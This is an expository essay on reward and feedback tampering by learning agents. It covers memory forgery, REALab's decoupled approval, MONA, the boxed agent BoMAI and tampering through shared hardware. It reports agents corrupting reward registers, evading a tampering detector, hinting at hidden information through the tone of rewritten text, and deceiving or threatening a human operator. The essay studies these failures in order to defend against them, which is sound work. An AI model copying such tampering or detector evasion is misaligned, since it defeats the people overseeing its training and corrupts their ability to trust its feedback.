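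Value reinforcement learning relies on a similar boundary around C. Suppose something changes the chess agent's stored probabilities so that u₂ has a probability of 1. B and C now both give a reward of 1 with certainty for losing with the rigged sensor, so that action is consistency-preserving. Its value is also 1, so the agent loses on purpose even though the theorem still holds.

The designs also depend on the agent's memory. Everitt and colleagues point out that a belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises. Hibbard's agent has to know which observations it overwrote. If something erased the overwriting from its record, the agent could not tell the fake observations from real ones.

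### Can an agent tell that its memory is false?

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring drop the assumption that memory is safe. At each step, the environment supplies the agent's entire memory, which may not match what happened. The agent has unlimited computing power, and its code remains protected.

The paper's first theorem is encouraging. A deterministic agent can go through its recorded observations and work out which action it would have taken after each one. If a recorded action differs, the record is false.

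The second theorem shows that, for any deterministic policy, an environment can keep altering the agent's memory without ever failing this check. The environment records N steps accurately, deletes about half of the new entries, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats the process. Every recorded action is still one the agent would have taken. With N = 10, the environment could make about 100 alterations in 1,000 steps, and the agent would remember only about 500 of those steps.

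A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that it would not be enough for every agent. An environment could prepare two complete histories of the right length, one with only 0s as observations and one with only 1s, and switch between them at each step. To pass the check, it has to fill in the actions that the agent would have taken. It can do this for a reinforcement-learning agent that settles into predictable behaviour. A knowledge-seeking agent never becomes fully predictable, so they argue that an environment could deceive it only a finite number of times. They give informal arguments rather than proofs for these claims about agents with clocks, and they note a possible gap in the argument about knowledge-seeking agents.

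Encrypting the memory would help only in environments that let the agent write to it. Unpredictable behaviour can also help. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and gives no reward as long as the agent repeats the action it took at the second step. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it gets 0 reward forever. An agent that picks at random between two actions averages a reward of 1/2 per step.

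An agent that knows its memory may be false is hard to design. It does not know what it has done or how many steps have passed. To choose an action, it has to predict its later actions, which it will also choose while unsure of its past, and this leads to an infinite regress. Orseau and Ring avoid the regress by considering every sequence of actions the agent could have taken, but they conclude that there may be no perfect way to assign probabilities to memories.

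### If something can write to the belief store

Suppose the agent can write to its belief store. The agent is 90% sure that the diamond is outside the goal area, so its belief state is (0.1, 0.9) and its reward is 0.1 per step. Delivering the diamond would raise the reward to 0.9, but writing (1, 0) to the store would raise it to 1.

What the agent does depends on how it predicts its later beliefs. If it predicts what the store will contain, it will issue the command, which is reward-input tampering again, now aimed at the belief store. If it instead works out what its present update rule would conclude from its predicted actions and observations, the command is worth only 0.1 per step, because it reveals nothing about the diamond, so the agent delivers the diamond. In Everitt and colleagues' equations, only the update rule can change a belief, so both designs give the same answer and they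 did not have to choose between them. A designer whose agent can reach its own belief store has to build the second design, and the agent's present beliefs and update rule must still be intact while it plans.

No choice of objective protects the agent if someone else writes to the store. An agent that finds (1, 0) there is certain that the diamond is in the goal area, so it collects full reward and has no reason to do anything more. The claims about its incentives may all be true, since it did not tamper and had no incentive to, but its reward no longer depends on whether it did the job. Everitt and Hutter similarly acknowledge that their theorem does not stop anyone else from rigging the agent's reward.

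Untampered observations can sometimes correct a falsified belief. Suppose an intruder writes (0.99, 0.01), and the agent then makes a series of independent observations, each nine times as likely if the diamond is outside the goal area as if it is inside. The agent's confidence that the diamond is inside falls to about 92% after one observation, 55% after two and 12% after three. The correction fails if the intruder writes to the store again after each observation. It also fails if the intruder writes (1, 0), because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero.

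The agent could look for signs of forgery by comparing its recorded actions with its policy. But this requires the full record, and a belief state is meant to let the agent plan without that record. A designer could keep a separate log, but would then have to protect it.

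## Does approval of actions not taken survive when the approval is stored in the world?

The agents in the last few sections predict where their actions will lead and pick the best plan, so a designer can take away a reason to tamper by changing how they score plans. A neural network that learns by reinforcement may not plan at all. After each action, a policy-gradient algorithm changes the network's parameters θ by

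α × (reward received) × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here α is the learning rate, π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move θ to make action a more likely. The formula uses whatever reward value reaches the algorithm, correct or not. Suppose an agent bumps into its reward sensor while collecting apples, and the reading jumps. The update makes the bump more likely, so training can turn an accident into a habit. Turner's argument that trained agents need not seek reward does not rule this out, because the update strengthens the bump whether or not the agent seeks reward.

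Uesato and colleagues propose a remedy called decoupled approval, which trains the agent on ratings of actions it did not necessarily take. The ratings still reach the agent through objects it can push.

### A reward made of two blocks

Kumar and colleagues describe the problem as a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process, which generalises an earlier model of corrupt rewards. Each time step has four parts:

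1. In state Sₜ, the agent takes an action Aₜ and sends a query Kₜ to whoever or whatever supervises it.
2. The supervisor answers with the true feedback, Dₜ₊₁ = δ(Sₜ, Kₜ).
3. The world moves to a new state, Sₜ₊₁.
4. The agent receives c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, Dₜ₊₁), where c is the corruption function.

The action can affect the feedback only by changing the state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is the action taken and the answer is the reward. The designer may choose a different kind of query and a different δ, but c is part of the environment. A separate reward function, which the agent never sees, measures how well the agent does the task.

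REALab, the simulator that Kumar and colleagues built on this model, has no reward channel. All feedback to the agent passes through registers, which are physical objects in the simulated room. The main type is the pair of blocks described earlier, a base and an offset. To write a number, the simulator places the offset block that far from the base block's original position. To read it, the simulator measures the offset block's distance from the base block's current position.

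Suppose the base block starts at position 0 and the true reward is 1 at every step, so the offset block sits at 1. If the agent pushes the offset block to 6, the reading is 6, but the next write puts the block back at 1. If the agent instead pushes the base block to −5, each write still puts the offset block at 1, so this reading and all later ones are 6. A single push can therefore add more to the observed reward than collecting every apple in the room. An ordinary reinforcement learner in REALab ignores the apples, goes straight to the registers and carries them off. Uesato and colleagues report that its observed returns were roughly 300 times the normal scale.

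### Rate one action, take another

A supervisor considers an action's long-term consequences when rating it, so the agent can maximise each rating separately and ignore future ones. An agent with this short horizon has no reason to cross the room to reach the register that stores the rating, but it still has a reason to alter a register already within reach.

The supervisor could prevent that by rating each action before the agent takes it, because an action cannot corrupt a rating that has already arrived. But then the agent would have to wait for an answer at every step. Decoupled approval avoids the wait:

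1. In state s, the agent samples an action a from its policy.
2. It samples a query k from the same policy, independently of a.
3. It takes action a, and the world moves to state s′.
4. The supervisor rates k, and the agent reads the possibly corrupted rating.
5. The training algorithm uses that reading to make k more or less likely.

The action that may have corrupted the rating gets no credit for it, unless the agent happened to sample the same action twice. The guarantee relies on the offset assumption from the first section, c(s, k, d) = d + c_s, which Uesato and colleagues call additive, query-independent corruption. The expected update is then

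E[(δ(s, k) + c_s′) × ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The last term is a product of two averages because c_s′ depends on the action taken, and k is independent of that action. The second of these averages is always zero:

Σ π(k | s) × ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible queries, whose probabilities add up to 1 whatever the parameters are. The corruption therefore drops out, and the expected update is the same as it would be with honest ratings.

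Uesato and colleagues have a small example with two actions, which we can call working and tampering. The supervisor gives working a rating of 1 and tampering a rating of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent reads. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose either, and a single parameter controls the probability of working. The four combinations of action and query are then equally likely:

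| Action taken | Action rated | Reading | Push towards working |
|---|---|---|---|
| work | work | 1 | +0.5 |
| work | tamper | 0 | 0 |
| tamper | work | 11 | +5.5 |
| tamper | tamper | 10 | −5 |

The average push is +0.25, the same as with honest ratings. If the agent always asked about the action it took, only the first and last rows would occur, and the average push would be −2.25, towards tampering.

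The errors cancel only on average. A single update can push hard in the wrong direction, and larger corruption takes more steps to cancel. Uesato and colleagues ran the policy-gradient version 100 times on this example from random starting points. In 95 runs, the agent favoured the desired action on more than 80% of steps. In some of the other five, the starting point was so unfavourable that the agent never explored enough to learn. No run succeeded when the agent asked about its own action.

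For a neural network, the guarantee covers each expected update, not the final policy. Training can still get stuck at a poor policy, as it can with feedback that has not been tampered with. Uesato and colleagues also prove a result for a version based on Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. If the estimates are stored in a table, this version converges to a policy with the highest true approval. Both results require the supervisor to give accurate ratings to actions whose results they may never see, but not to recognise tampering.

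### Unlocking a door

Uesato and colleagues tested neural networks in a REALab task called Unlock Door. A large room contains small apples worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Eating the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small ones first.

The ratings came from a network trained with access to the true rewards and not taught to penalise tampering. An episode counted as tampering if a register's reading ever differed by more than 10 from the number written to it. Most agents trained for about 100 million steps, and each result below is the average of two training runs.

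| Agent | Episodes with tampering | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| The same, given true rewards directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

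The agent that received true rewards directly had nothing to gain from the registers, so its 6% is a baseline for accidental bumps. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that baseline.

Before training, the tampering detector caught every episode in which a separate agent tampered. But an agent trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks and move each one a little at a time, and it tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

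Most of the fall in tampering came with the switch from rewards to approval. Agents that queried approval for the actions they took mostly gathered apples, and tampered when an apple brought them close to a register. Decoupling then cut tampering from 18% to 6% for policy gradients, but raised the return by only 0.3, which is within the variation between training runs. The approval agents learned from a network that could already do the task. Their high returns show that agents can learn from such a network through a register they can corrupt, but not how well they would do with a supervisor who is often wrong.

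In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the rating network had learned to avoid tampering. The ordinary reinforcement learning agent tampered in 68% of episodes, but every approval agent, decoupled or not, tampered in 3% or fewer. A short horizon may therefore be enough without decoupling if the supervisor already rates tampering low. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random decision processes, each with 10 states and 4 actions, in which the possible corruption was much larger than the rewards. Agents trained with decoupled policy gradients reached 80% of the supervisor's own return in all of them, while agents trained on approval of the action taken did so in 35%.

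The form of the feedback matters too. Imitators received the number of the action a demonstrator would take. If a bump adds 2 to every later reading, all actions' ratings rise equally and their order stays the same, but an imitator that should copy action 3 will copy action 5. With feedback from registers, imitators earned half or a quarter of their usual return.

### When the query and the action are linked

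The proof requires the query and the action to be independent, but they can be dependent even if the program samples them separately. Uesato and colleagues found this failure in the Q-learning version. While tampering has the highest estimated value, the agent usually samples it as both its action and its query, so ratings of tampering usually include the bonus. When working has the higher estimate, the agent usually samples working both times, so the bonus disappears and the estimate for working falls back.

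The two samples are independent at each step, but they are correlated over the whole run because both follow the changing policy. To correct for this, the algorithm makes larger updates for queries it was less likely to ask. With the correction, 98 of 100 runs favoured the desired action on more than 80% of steps. Without it, only 15 did.

The policy-gradient proof also fails if the agent can see the query before it acts. The average of c_s′ × ∇ log π(k | s) no longer splits into two factors, leaving the covariance between the two terms, which need not be zero. In the example with two actions, suppose the agent copies the query with probability ρ and otherwise chooses at random as before. Ratings of working then average 6 − 5ρ, and ratings of tampering average 5 + 5ρ, so training favours tampering once ρ exceeds 0.1. The more an agent can corrupt its feedback, the closer to perfect the independence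 has to be. If tampering added 1,000 to the reading instead of 10, copying one query in a thousand would be enough to cancel the advantage of working.

The queried action and the action taken could become linked in several ways. REALab also stores the query in a register, which is an object in the same room. The published algorithm samples the action at the same time as the query, so the agent cannot react to it. But Uesato and colleagues want supervisors to be able to answer later, so a query could stay unanswered for several steps, and an agent that saw it could act on it. A programming error could also link the two actions. If both samples used the same random seed, the agent would always ask about the action it takes, and decoupled approval would become ordinary approval.

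### When corruption depends on the query

Uesato and colleagues accept that their condition on the corruption function is too strong for many real settings. It fails if some actions are what they call self-aggrandizing, meaning that each raises the ratings only of queries about itself. In that case, training maximises the true rating of k plus the average bonus that k receives.

Suppose the supervisor rates working 1 and bribery 0, and a bribe adds 10 to the rating of bribery alone. If the agent bribes with probability p, a query about bribery gets the bonus only when the agent also bribes, so bribery's average rating is 10p. When p is below 0.1, working has the higher average, and training makes bribery rarer. If the agent starts out bribing 20% of the time, bribery averages 2, and training makes it more common. If the agent instead asked about the action it took, bribery would always be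 rated 10, so decoupling the query from the action still helps when bribery is rare at first. Uesato and colleagues suspect that such a guarantee may be provable.

Bribes with lasting effects weaken this protection. Suppose each bribe works for 50 steps and the agent cannot tell whether one is in force. Even if the agent bribes on only 1% of steps, a bribe will be in force about 40% of the time. Queries about bribery then return an average approval of about 4, and training favours bribery.

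Uesato and colleagues' paper opens with the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings, which could involve both kinds of corruption. If the assistant makes the user rate everything more generously, the change is close to a fixed offset. If it gets the user hooked on a game, the higher ratings go mainly to its suggestions to play that game. REALab does not strictly meet the condition either, but Kumar and colleagues note that its two-block registers cannot permanently raise the feedback for one action. The Unlock Door results therefore do not test the method against that kind of corruption.

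In language models, errors in the feedback can be correlated with the content of the answer. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI". They had GPT-4.1 rank the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the rankings. When two answers differed mainly in whether they contained the word, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without it 79% of the time, but the reward model preferred the one with it 77% of the time. This happened because the rankings record which answer was better but not why.

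Reinforcement learning on this reward raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%. Taking one answer and rating another would not have prevented this, because the rated answers themselves contained the misleading word. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between quality and bias, so their experiment shows how training can amplify such a link, but not how often one arises by itself.

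### Keeping the short horizon without the second sample

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) also use approval and a short horizon in *MONA*, but their agent receives ratings of the actions it takes. It learns to maximise its reward for the present step plus the supervisor's estimate of how useful the action will be later. They prove with an influence diagram that such an agent has an incentive to control its present state and rewards, but not later ones. It has no reason to set up a later chance to tamper, but may still have a reason to mislead the person rating its current action. David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, confirms on the podcast AXRP (2025) that an agent may still seek high approval "via bad means" within one step. The agents in Unlock Door that asked about their own actions worked in much the same way, and they tampered when a register was close by.

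MONA's test of sensor tampering is a gridworld called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes in and loses 0.01 per step, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, but agents with a horizon of one step did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference with the published code.

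Farquhar and colleagues also tested a way of rating actions that they consider conceptually related to decoupled approval. After each action, a frozen copy of the agent finished the task, and the result served as the rating. The task was to judge loan applications by first rewriting each one without the applicant's nationality, then deciding from the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct answer. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and the frozen copy responded to the tone. Freezing the copy removed any incentive for the agent to coordinate with its later self, but the agent could still coordinate with the copy.

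Farquhar and colleagues conclude that ratings should depend on whether a plan looks good to the supervisor, not on its results. As a result, the agent will not learn good strategies that the supervisor cannot recognise. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant.

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents a training method based on the idea behind current-reward-function optimisation. Many practical defences keep an agent close to a policy known to be safe, which also limits how much it can improve. The method is meant to ease this trade-off between safety and improvement.

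### What REALab keeps outside the room

Kumar and colleagues describe REALab as only partially embedded. An agent in the simulated room can move the blocks that hold its feedback, but it cannot alter its own source code or the internal activations of its network. The program that samples actions and queries, the parameters θ, the update rule and the network that computes the ratings are all outside the room. In the experiments, the agent's observations also reached the rating network directly, because a two-block register can hold only one number. Kumar and colleagues consider partial embedding a good compromise between limiting computation and modelling the most important tampering problems.

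The proof needs a little more protection than the simulator gives. It assumes that the supervisor rates the same action that the update later makes more or less likely, but the query travels through a register that the agent can push. If a push swapped the two queries in the example, the supervisor would rate working when the algorithm had asked about tampering, and tampering when it had asked about working. The average update would then be −0.25 instead of +0.25, even if every rating reached the agent intact.

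If the parameters were also in the room, the agent could change its policy without any feedback. Suppose a block's position stores the parameter that controls the probability of working, and the learning rate is 0.1. When the agent is equally likely to work or tamper, training moves the parameter towards working by an average of 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 per step. If each act of tampering also moves the block 0.1 in the other direction, that shifts the parameter back by an average of 0.05 per step. The agent therefore drifts towards tampering, and drifts faster the more it tampers, even though the expected update from its ratings matches the proof exactly.

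## What if the proof assumes a physical wall?

In REALab, the agent cannot reach its own program because the experimenters left the program out of the simulated room. A designer could also lock a real agent in a real room. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) prove a theorem about an agent like this, which they call BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). Their boundary is the physical assumption that no information leaves the room while the door is closed.

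### A room with one door

BoMAI runs on a computer in a locked room with a human operator. Its actions are short texts on a screen. After each one, the operator types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. An episode lasts a fixed number of steps. The operator can press a button to open the door early, but the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining step gets a reward of 0. The next episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again.

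BoMAI tries to maximise its reward for the current episode only. It cannot affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all of that reward. It therefore gains nothing by changing the outside world, which is why Cohen and colleagues call it unambitious. MONA's agents similarly ignore whatever comes after the present step. BoMAI plans over a whole episode, but the door ensures that it affects the outside world only after the episode ends.

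BoMAI learns how its environment works by assigning probabilities to many world-models and updating them by Bayes' rule. It plans with the most probable one. In some episodes, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses the actions instead. The more BoMAI expects to learn from such an episode, the more likely it is to hand over control. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of handing over falls to zero, and that in the limit BoMAI earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

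### Two models of where the reward is

An influence diagram of this set-up has no path from an action through the outside world to a reward in the same episode. But BoMAI plans using its beliefs, which may not match the diagram. Cohen and colleagues describe the rewards of a finished episode as "set in silicon", because they are stored in computer memory that something could later change.

BoMAI might consider two world-models. In one, its reward is the number the operator enters. In the other, its reward is the number the memory ends up holding, even if that number changes after the door opens. If nothing has ever altered the memory, both models fit everything BoMAI has seen. But under the second model, events outside the room could raise its reward for an episode that is already over, so BoMAI has a reason to influence them.

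Observation cannot settle this, just as it could not distinguish the magic box from the camera, so the prior has to favour the first model. Cohen and colleagues represent each world-model as a Turing machine with unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells of working memory during one. A model's prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so each extra cell multiplies the weight by β.

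The first model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and update it afterwards. The second must work out what will happen outside before it can predict a reward, which should take more memory. If it needs 10 more memory cells and β is 0.1, its prior weight is ten billion times smaller, other things being equal.

A Turing machine can store information in its internal states instead of on its tape. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) therefore penalises these states too. Doubling the number of states counts as adding one tape cell.

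### The theorem and its assumption about memory

A world-model is benign if the reward it predicts matches some feature of the real world that BoMAI's actions in that episode cannot affect by way of the outside world. The theorem says that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models approaches 1. The proof combines three claims:

1. BoMAI's most probable model eventually predicts the results of its own policy almost perfectly.
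2. If β is small enough, this model will very probably end up needing no more memory during an episode than a perfectly accurate model, μ.
3. Any model that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than μ.

Together, these claims imply that the most probable model is benign. Cohen and colleagues prove the first two and assume the third, which they call the Space Requirements Assumption. It is based on the idea that modelling the room and the outside world takes more memory than modelling the room alone.

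As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues found the smallest of the neural networks that performed above the median on each of ten simulated control tasks. The widest layer in these networks ranged from 8 to 1,600 units, and tasks with more variables generally had wider networks. But two versions of a walking task, each with 24 variables, had widths of 400 and 1,600, so the number of variables isn't the only factor. The paper claims only to show that researchers can test the assumption. A better test would compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

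The Space Requirements Assumption, which concerns memory, also depends on the wall. If outside events could change the rewards for the episode that caused them, a perfectly accurate model would have to include this effect, so μ itself would not be benign. The assumption would then be false, because μ cannot need more memory than itself. Cohen and colleagues also assume, "like all results in computer science", that nobody has tampered with the computer running the algorithm.

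The theorem does not give the number of episodes before BoMAI plans only with benign models. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI should learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. Learning enough to make elaborate plans involving the outside world should take much longer, because BoMAI never observes that world directly.

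A smaller β makes the theorem's conclusion more likely but can slow learning. Suppose μ uses 1,000 more cells than some crude model, and each episode makes μ ten times more probable relative to that model. Then μ takes about 1,000 episodes to overtake the crude model if β is 0.1, and about 2,000 if β is 0.01.

### What BoMAI may do inside the room

The wall separates BoMAI and its reward process from the rest of the world, but not from each other. The operator who enters the rewards is in the room, and BoMAI benefits from anything that makes the operator enter a higher number. If we treat the operator as the implemented reward function, deceiving the operator is reward-input tampering, and the theorem does not rule it out.

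Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only as far as the operator can recognise a correct answer. They do not consider this dangerous, because people can discover a faulty answer and try again. For example, a team could ask for a new proposal in one episode and for the best argument against it in the next. BoMAI has no incentive to defend its earlier proposal, since it maximises reward only for the current episode.

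They take threats more seriously. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. They answer that BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, so the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing. This works if the operator recognises the threat. But an operator who leaves with what looks like a useful answer will probably use it, since the room exists to produce useful answers.

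Because BoMAI is indifferent to the outside world, it also has no reason to avoid damaging that world. An answer can earn full reward in the room and still do harm when someone applies it, even though BoMAI had no incentive to cause that harm.

### Caution in place of a wall

BoMAI is unambitious only if a benign model becomes its most probable one. The pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* judges each plan by its worst value under any plausible model, and it needs a benign model only to remain plausible. To choose the plausible models, the agent starts with the most probable and adds the next most probable until together they cover a fixed share, b, of its beliefs, such as 95%.

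Cohen and Hutter prove that such an agent will probably not be the first to cause an event that has never happened before. Let E be such an event, and let μ_E be a model that agrees with the true one until E happens and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, μ_E fits every observation exactly as well as the true model does. If b is high enough, the agent therefore always takes μ_E into account, and any plan that starts by causing E has a worst-case value of 0. The agent then does something else or, if every plan has a worst-case value of 0, lets a mentor choose.

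The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − b) / w(μ_E),

where w(μ_E) is the prior probability of μ_E. If that is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires b to be 0.99999999. In Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument, a hypothesis that the agent could not rule out gave it a reason to tamper. Here, a hypothesis that it cannot rule out stops it from acting, even though the hypothesis may be false.

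Cohen and Hutter apply this idea to reward tampering only informally. In their keyboard example, they say that taking over the keyboard would presumably have a small value under the operator-satisfaction model. Because that value is small rather than zero, the agent avoids tampering only if some other plan has a better worst case. They say that reassuring arguments like this one need more rigour than worrying ones, and they do not claim to have settled the matter.

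The theorem gives a stronger guarantee if tampering counts as E. This requires that some program within the agent's limits on time and memory can determine from the agent's history and next action whether E is happening. The designers do not have to write this program or even know how to define E. But the theorem does not cover tampering that leaves no trace in the agent's record of its actions, observations and rewards.

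The guarantee also depends on the mentor, because it does not cover events that the mentor causes. If the mentor tampers even once and the reward stays above 0, μ_E is refuted and no longer deters the agent. The mentor must never carry out a dangerous plan, but doesn't have to recognise such plans or supervise the agent.

A related result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, provided that a program within the same limits can identify such actions. The agent may still take other actions more often than the mentor does. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives twice as much reward. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is. So if a mentor would tamper once in a thousand steps, the result does not rule out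 an agent that tampers far more often.

The agent's own computation has to be intact too. The agent might be able to reach the reward keyboard safely, but only if nothing can alter its list of hypotheses. The theorem assumes exact Bayesian updating over a huge set of models that includes the true one, which Cohen and Hutter acknowledge is intractable. An approximation that kept only the thousand most probable models might drop μ_E, which probably has a low prior probability. A memory fault that set μ_E's probability to 0 would remove it permanently.

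### How long does a wall have to hold?

Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working indefinitely as agents become more capable. A defender of walls can reply that a wall only has to hold for a particular system while that system is running.

The design for BoMAI's room gives this reply some support. Cohen and colleagues assume that information can travel only through waves in matter, pieces of matter, light or gravitational waves, and make two assumptions about what an operator can physically do. They then argue that builders could keep the information leaving the room in an episode below a chosen number of bits. The limit comes partly from how much energy a person can produce in the time available, which does not depend on the agent's intelligence. They leave part of the engineering unsolved.

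This argument supports a small limit on how much information gets out, but the influence diagram assumes that none does. A small leak would not by itself give BoMAI an incentive, because the leak's effects would also have to affect rewards in the same episode. But the theorem makes no allowance for leaks, so it can't be used to work out how small a leak would have to be.

Everitt and colleagues' objection also concerns an agent with a reason to get past its defences. A BoMAI that plans with a benign model has no such reason, so the wall does not have to withstand its efforts. But it has no reason only because the wall works and it has learned this. If it discovered a flaw that let it raise its reward from outside, it would have both the opportunity and a reason to do so.

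The reply also fits badly with a theorem about the limit of many episodes. Suppose the wall has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in each episode, independently of the others. The chance of at least one failure is about 1% over 100 episodes, but about 63% over 10,000. A designer who wants to run BoMAI briefly can rely on the wall but not on the theorem, which guarantees benign planning only after an unknown number of episodes. Cohen and colleagues also expect BoMAI to become far better than people at earning reward as it runs, so a wall that was adequate for the first episode may not be adequate later.

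The objection is strongest for what happens inside the room, where a more capable BoMAI is more persuasive and the operator controls both the reward and the door. The computer is also in the room, and in Cohen and colleagues' design the operator can see its screen but cannot reach its hardware. The walls do not separate BoMAI's program from the memory that stores its reward, because both are inside the room.

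## What breaks when the agent and its reward run on the same hardware?

An agent that runs on the same machine as its reward program shares memory, processor time and a power supply with it. The agent might change its reward just by computing its next action, no matter which action it then takes.

Orseau and Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an embedded agent affects its environment whenever it computes. A processor draws current, gives off heat, writes to memory and takes time. Engineers design digital hardware so that these side effects rarely change a program's result. But the proofs about incentives require that the agent's computation never affect the reward except through the action the agent chooses.

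### An arrow from the computation

In a causal influence diagram, the agent affects the world only through the value of its decision node. If the agent moves left, the consequences in the diagram are the same whether it searched for a millisecond or an hour. We can represent the search by adding a node Cₖ for everything the machine physically does while it chooses the action Aₖ.

A current-reward-function agent runs its reward program on many predicted states before it acts, so an arrow leads from Θₖ to Cₖ. If this work drains a battery or warms a sensor, another arrow leads from Cₖ to the next state:

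Θₖ → Cₖ → Sₖ₊₁.

This path bypasses the action, so the reward function is no longer private. Everitt and colleagues rely on privacy in their claims about TI-considering agents, which plan for later changes to their objective, and TI-ignoring agents, which do not. The predictive model also affects what the machine computes, so a similar path breaks their claims about agents with belief-based rewards.

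Suppose a delivery robot has 100 units of charge. Each step of driving uses 1 unit, and running its slow reward program uses another, so the battery lasts 50 steps. The robot delivers one parcel every 10 steps, or 5 in total. A reward program that always returned 0 would use almost no power, so the battery would last nearly 100 steps. A TI-ignoring robot does not expect a new reward program to affect its later choices, so it expects to deliver almost 10 parcels if it installs this one. It installs the program and then has no reason to deliver anything.

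A TI-considering robot foresees this and rejects the empty program. But it may accept an approximation that needs less computation and sends one parcel in five to the wrong address, because about 8 correct deliveries are better than 5. This would contradict the original claim that the robot's only possible instrumental goal for its reward function is to preserve it.

The computation can also alter the reward program or the stored reward directly. In some computer memory, very frequent access to one group of cells can change the data in neighbouring cells. If the reward is stored as eight binary digits next to the planner's working memory, changing one digit can turn 1 (00000001) into 129 (10000001). If the disturbance reaches the reward program while the planner is running it, the diagram would need a loop from Θₖ to Cₖ and back, which the notation does not allow. A modeller could remove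 the loop by using shorter time steps, but the reward function might then change several times during one decision.

Decoupled approval is vulnerable in a different way, because the proof by Uesato and colleagues assumes that corruption does not depend on the query. On shared hardware, processing a query is itself a computation that could corrupt the reading. In their example of working (rated 1) and tampering (rated 0), suppose that processing a query about tampering disturbs the memory and adds 1.5 to the reading. For an agent equally likely to choose either action, the average push changes from +0.25, towards working, to −0.125, towards tampering. The query alone produces this bonus, unlike in the bribery example, so sampling the action separately does not help.

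Cohen and colleagues' theorem about BoMAI would also not rule out BoMAI's computation changing the memory that stores its reward. That change would stay inside the room, so a world-model that predicted it could still be benign.

An agent computed by its environment can have a proper boundary if its internal state depends only on itself and its declared input cells. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) proves this and gives Conway's Game of Life as one example of a suitable environment. The Game of Life is a grid in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours.

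Suppose an agent's internal state fills a 10 by 10 block of cells in this grid. Any of the block's 44 neighbouring cells may affect it in one step. If the designer declares only 4 of them as inputs, the theorem does not apply unless something prevents the other 40 from affecting the agent. Cells along the block's edge can also affect their neighbours outside, whether or not the designer has declared those neighbours as outputs.

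### Circuits with undeclared connections

Two older experiments show that real hardware can have connections its designers did not intend. In the first, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) used artificial evolution to configure a chip made of small logic cells, with software setting the cells' functions and connections. The experiment used a 10-by-10-cell corner of the chip, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz signal without a clock or any components outside the chip. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, but one cycle of these signals lasts at least a tenth of a millisecond.

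The search began with 50 random configurations. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, applied five half-second bursts of each signal, and scored how much the circuit's average output voltage differed between signals. For the next generation, it kept the best configuration and produced 49 others by combining and mutating high scorers. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts when the signal changed.

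Thompson then traced every wired path to the output and found that these paths included only about half of the cells and wires. Next, a program held individual cells at constant values and released them if performance suffered. Thirty-two cells had to stay active, including some with no wired path to the output. Holding one of these constant severely degraded the circuit, even though no other cell used the value it computed. Thompson suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

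A map of the wired paths works like an influence diagram. By the missing-path rule, a cell with no path to the output cannot affect it. The map left out some of the physical connections, so the experiment does not refute the rule.

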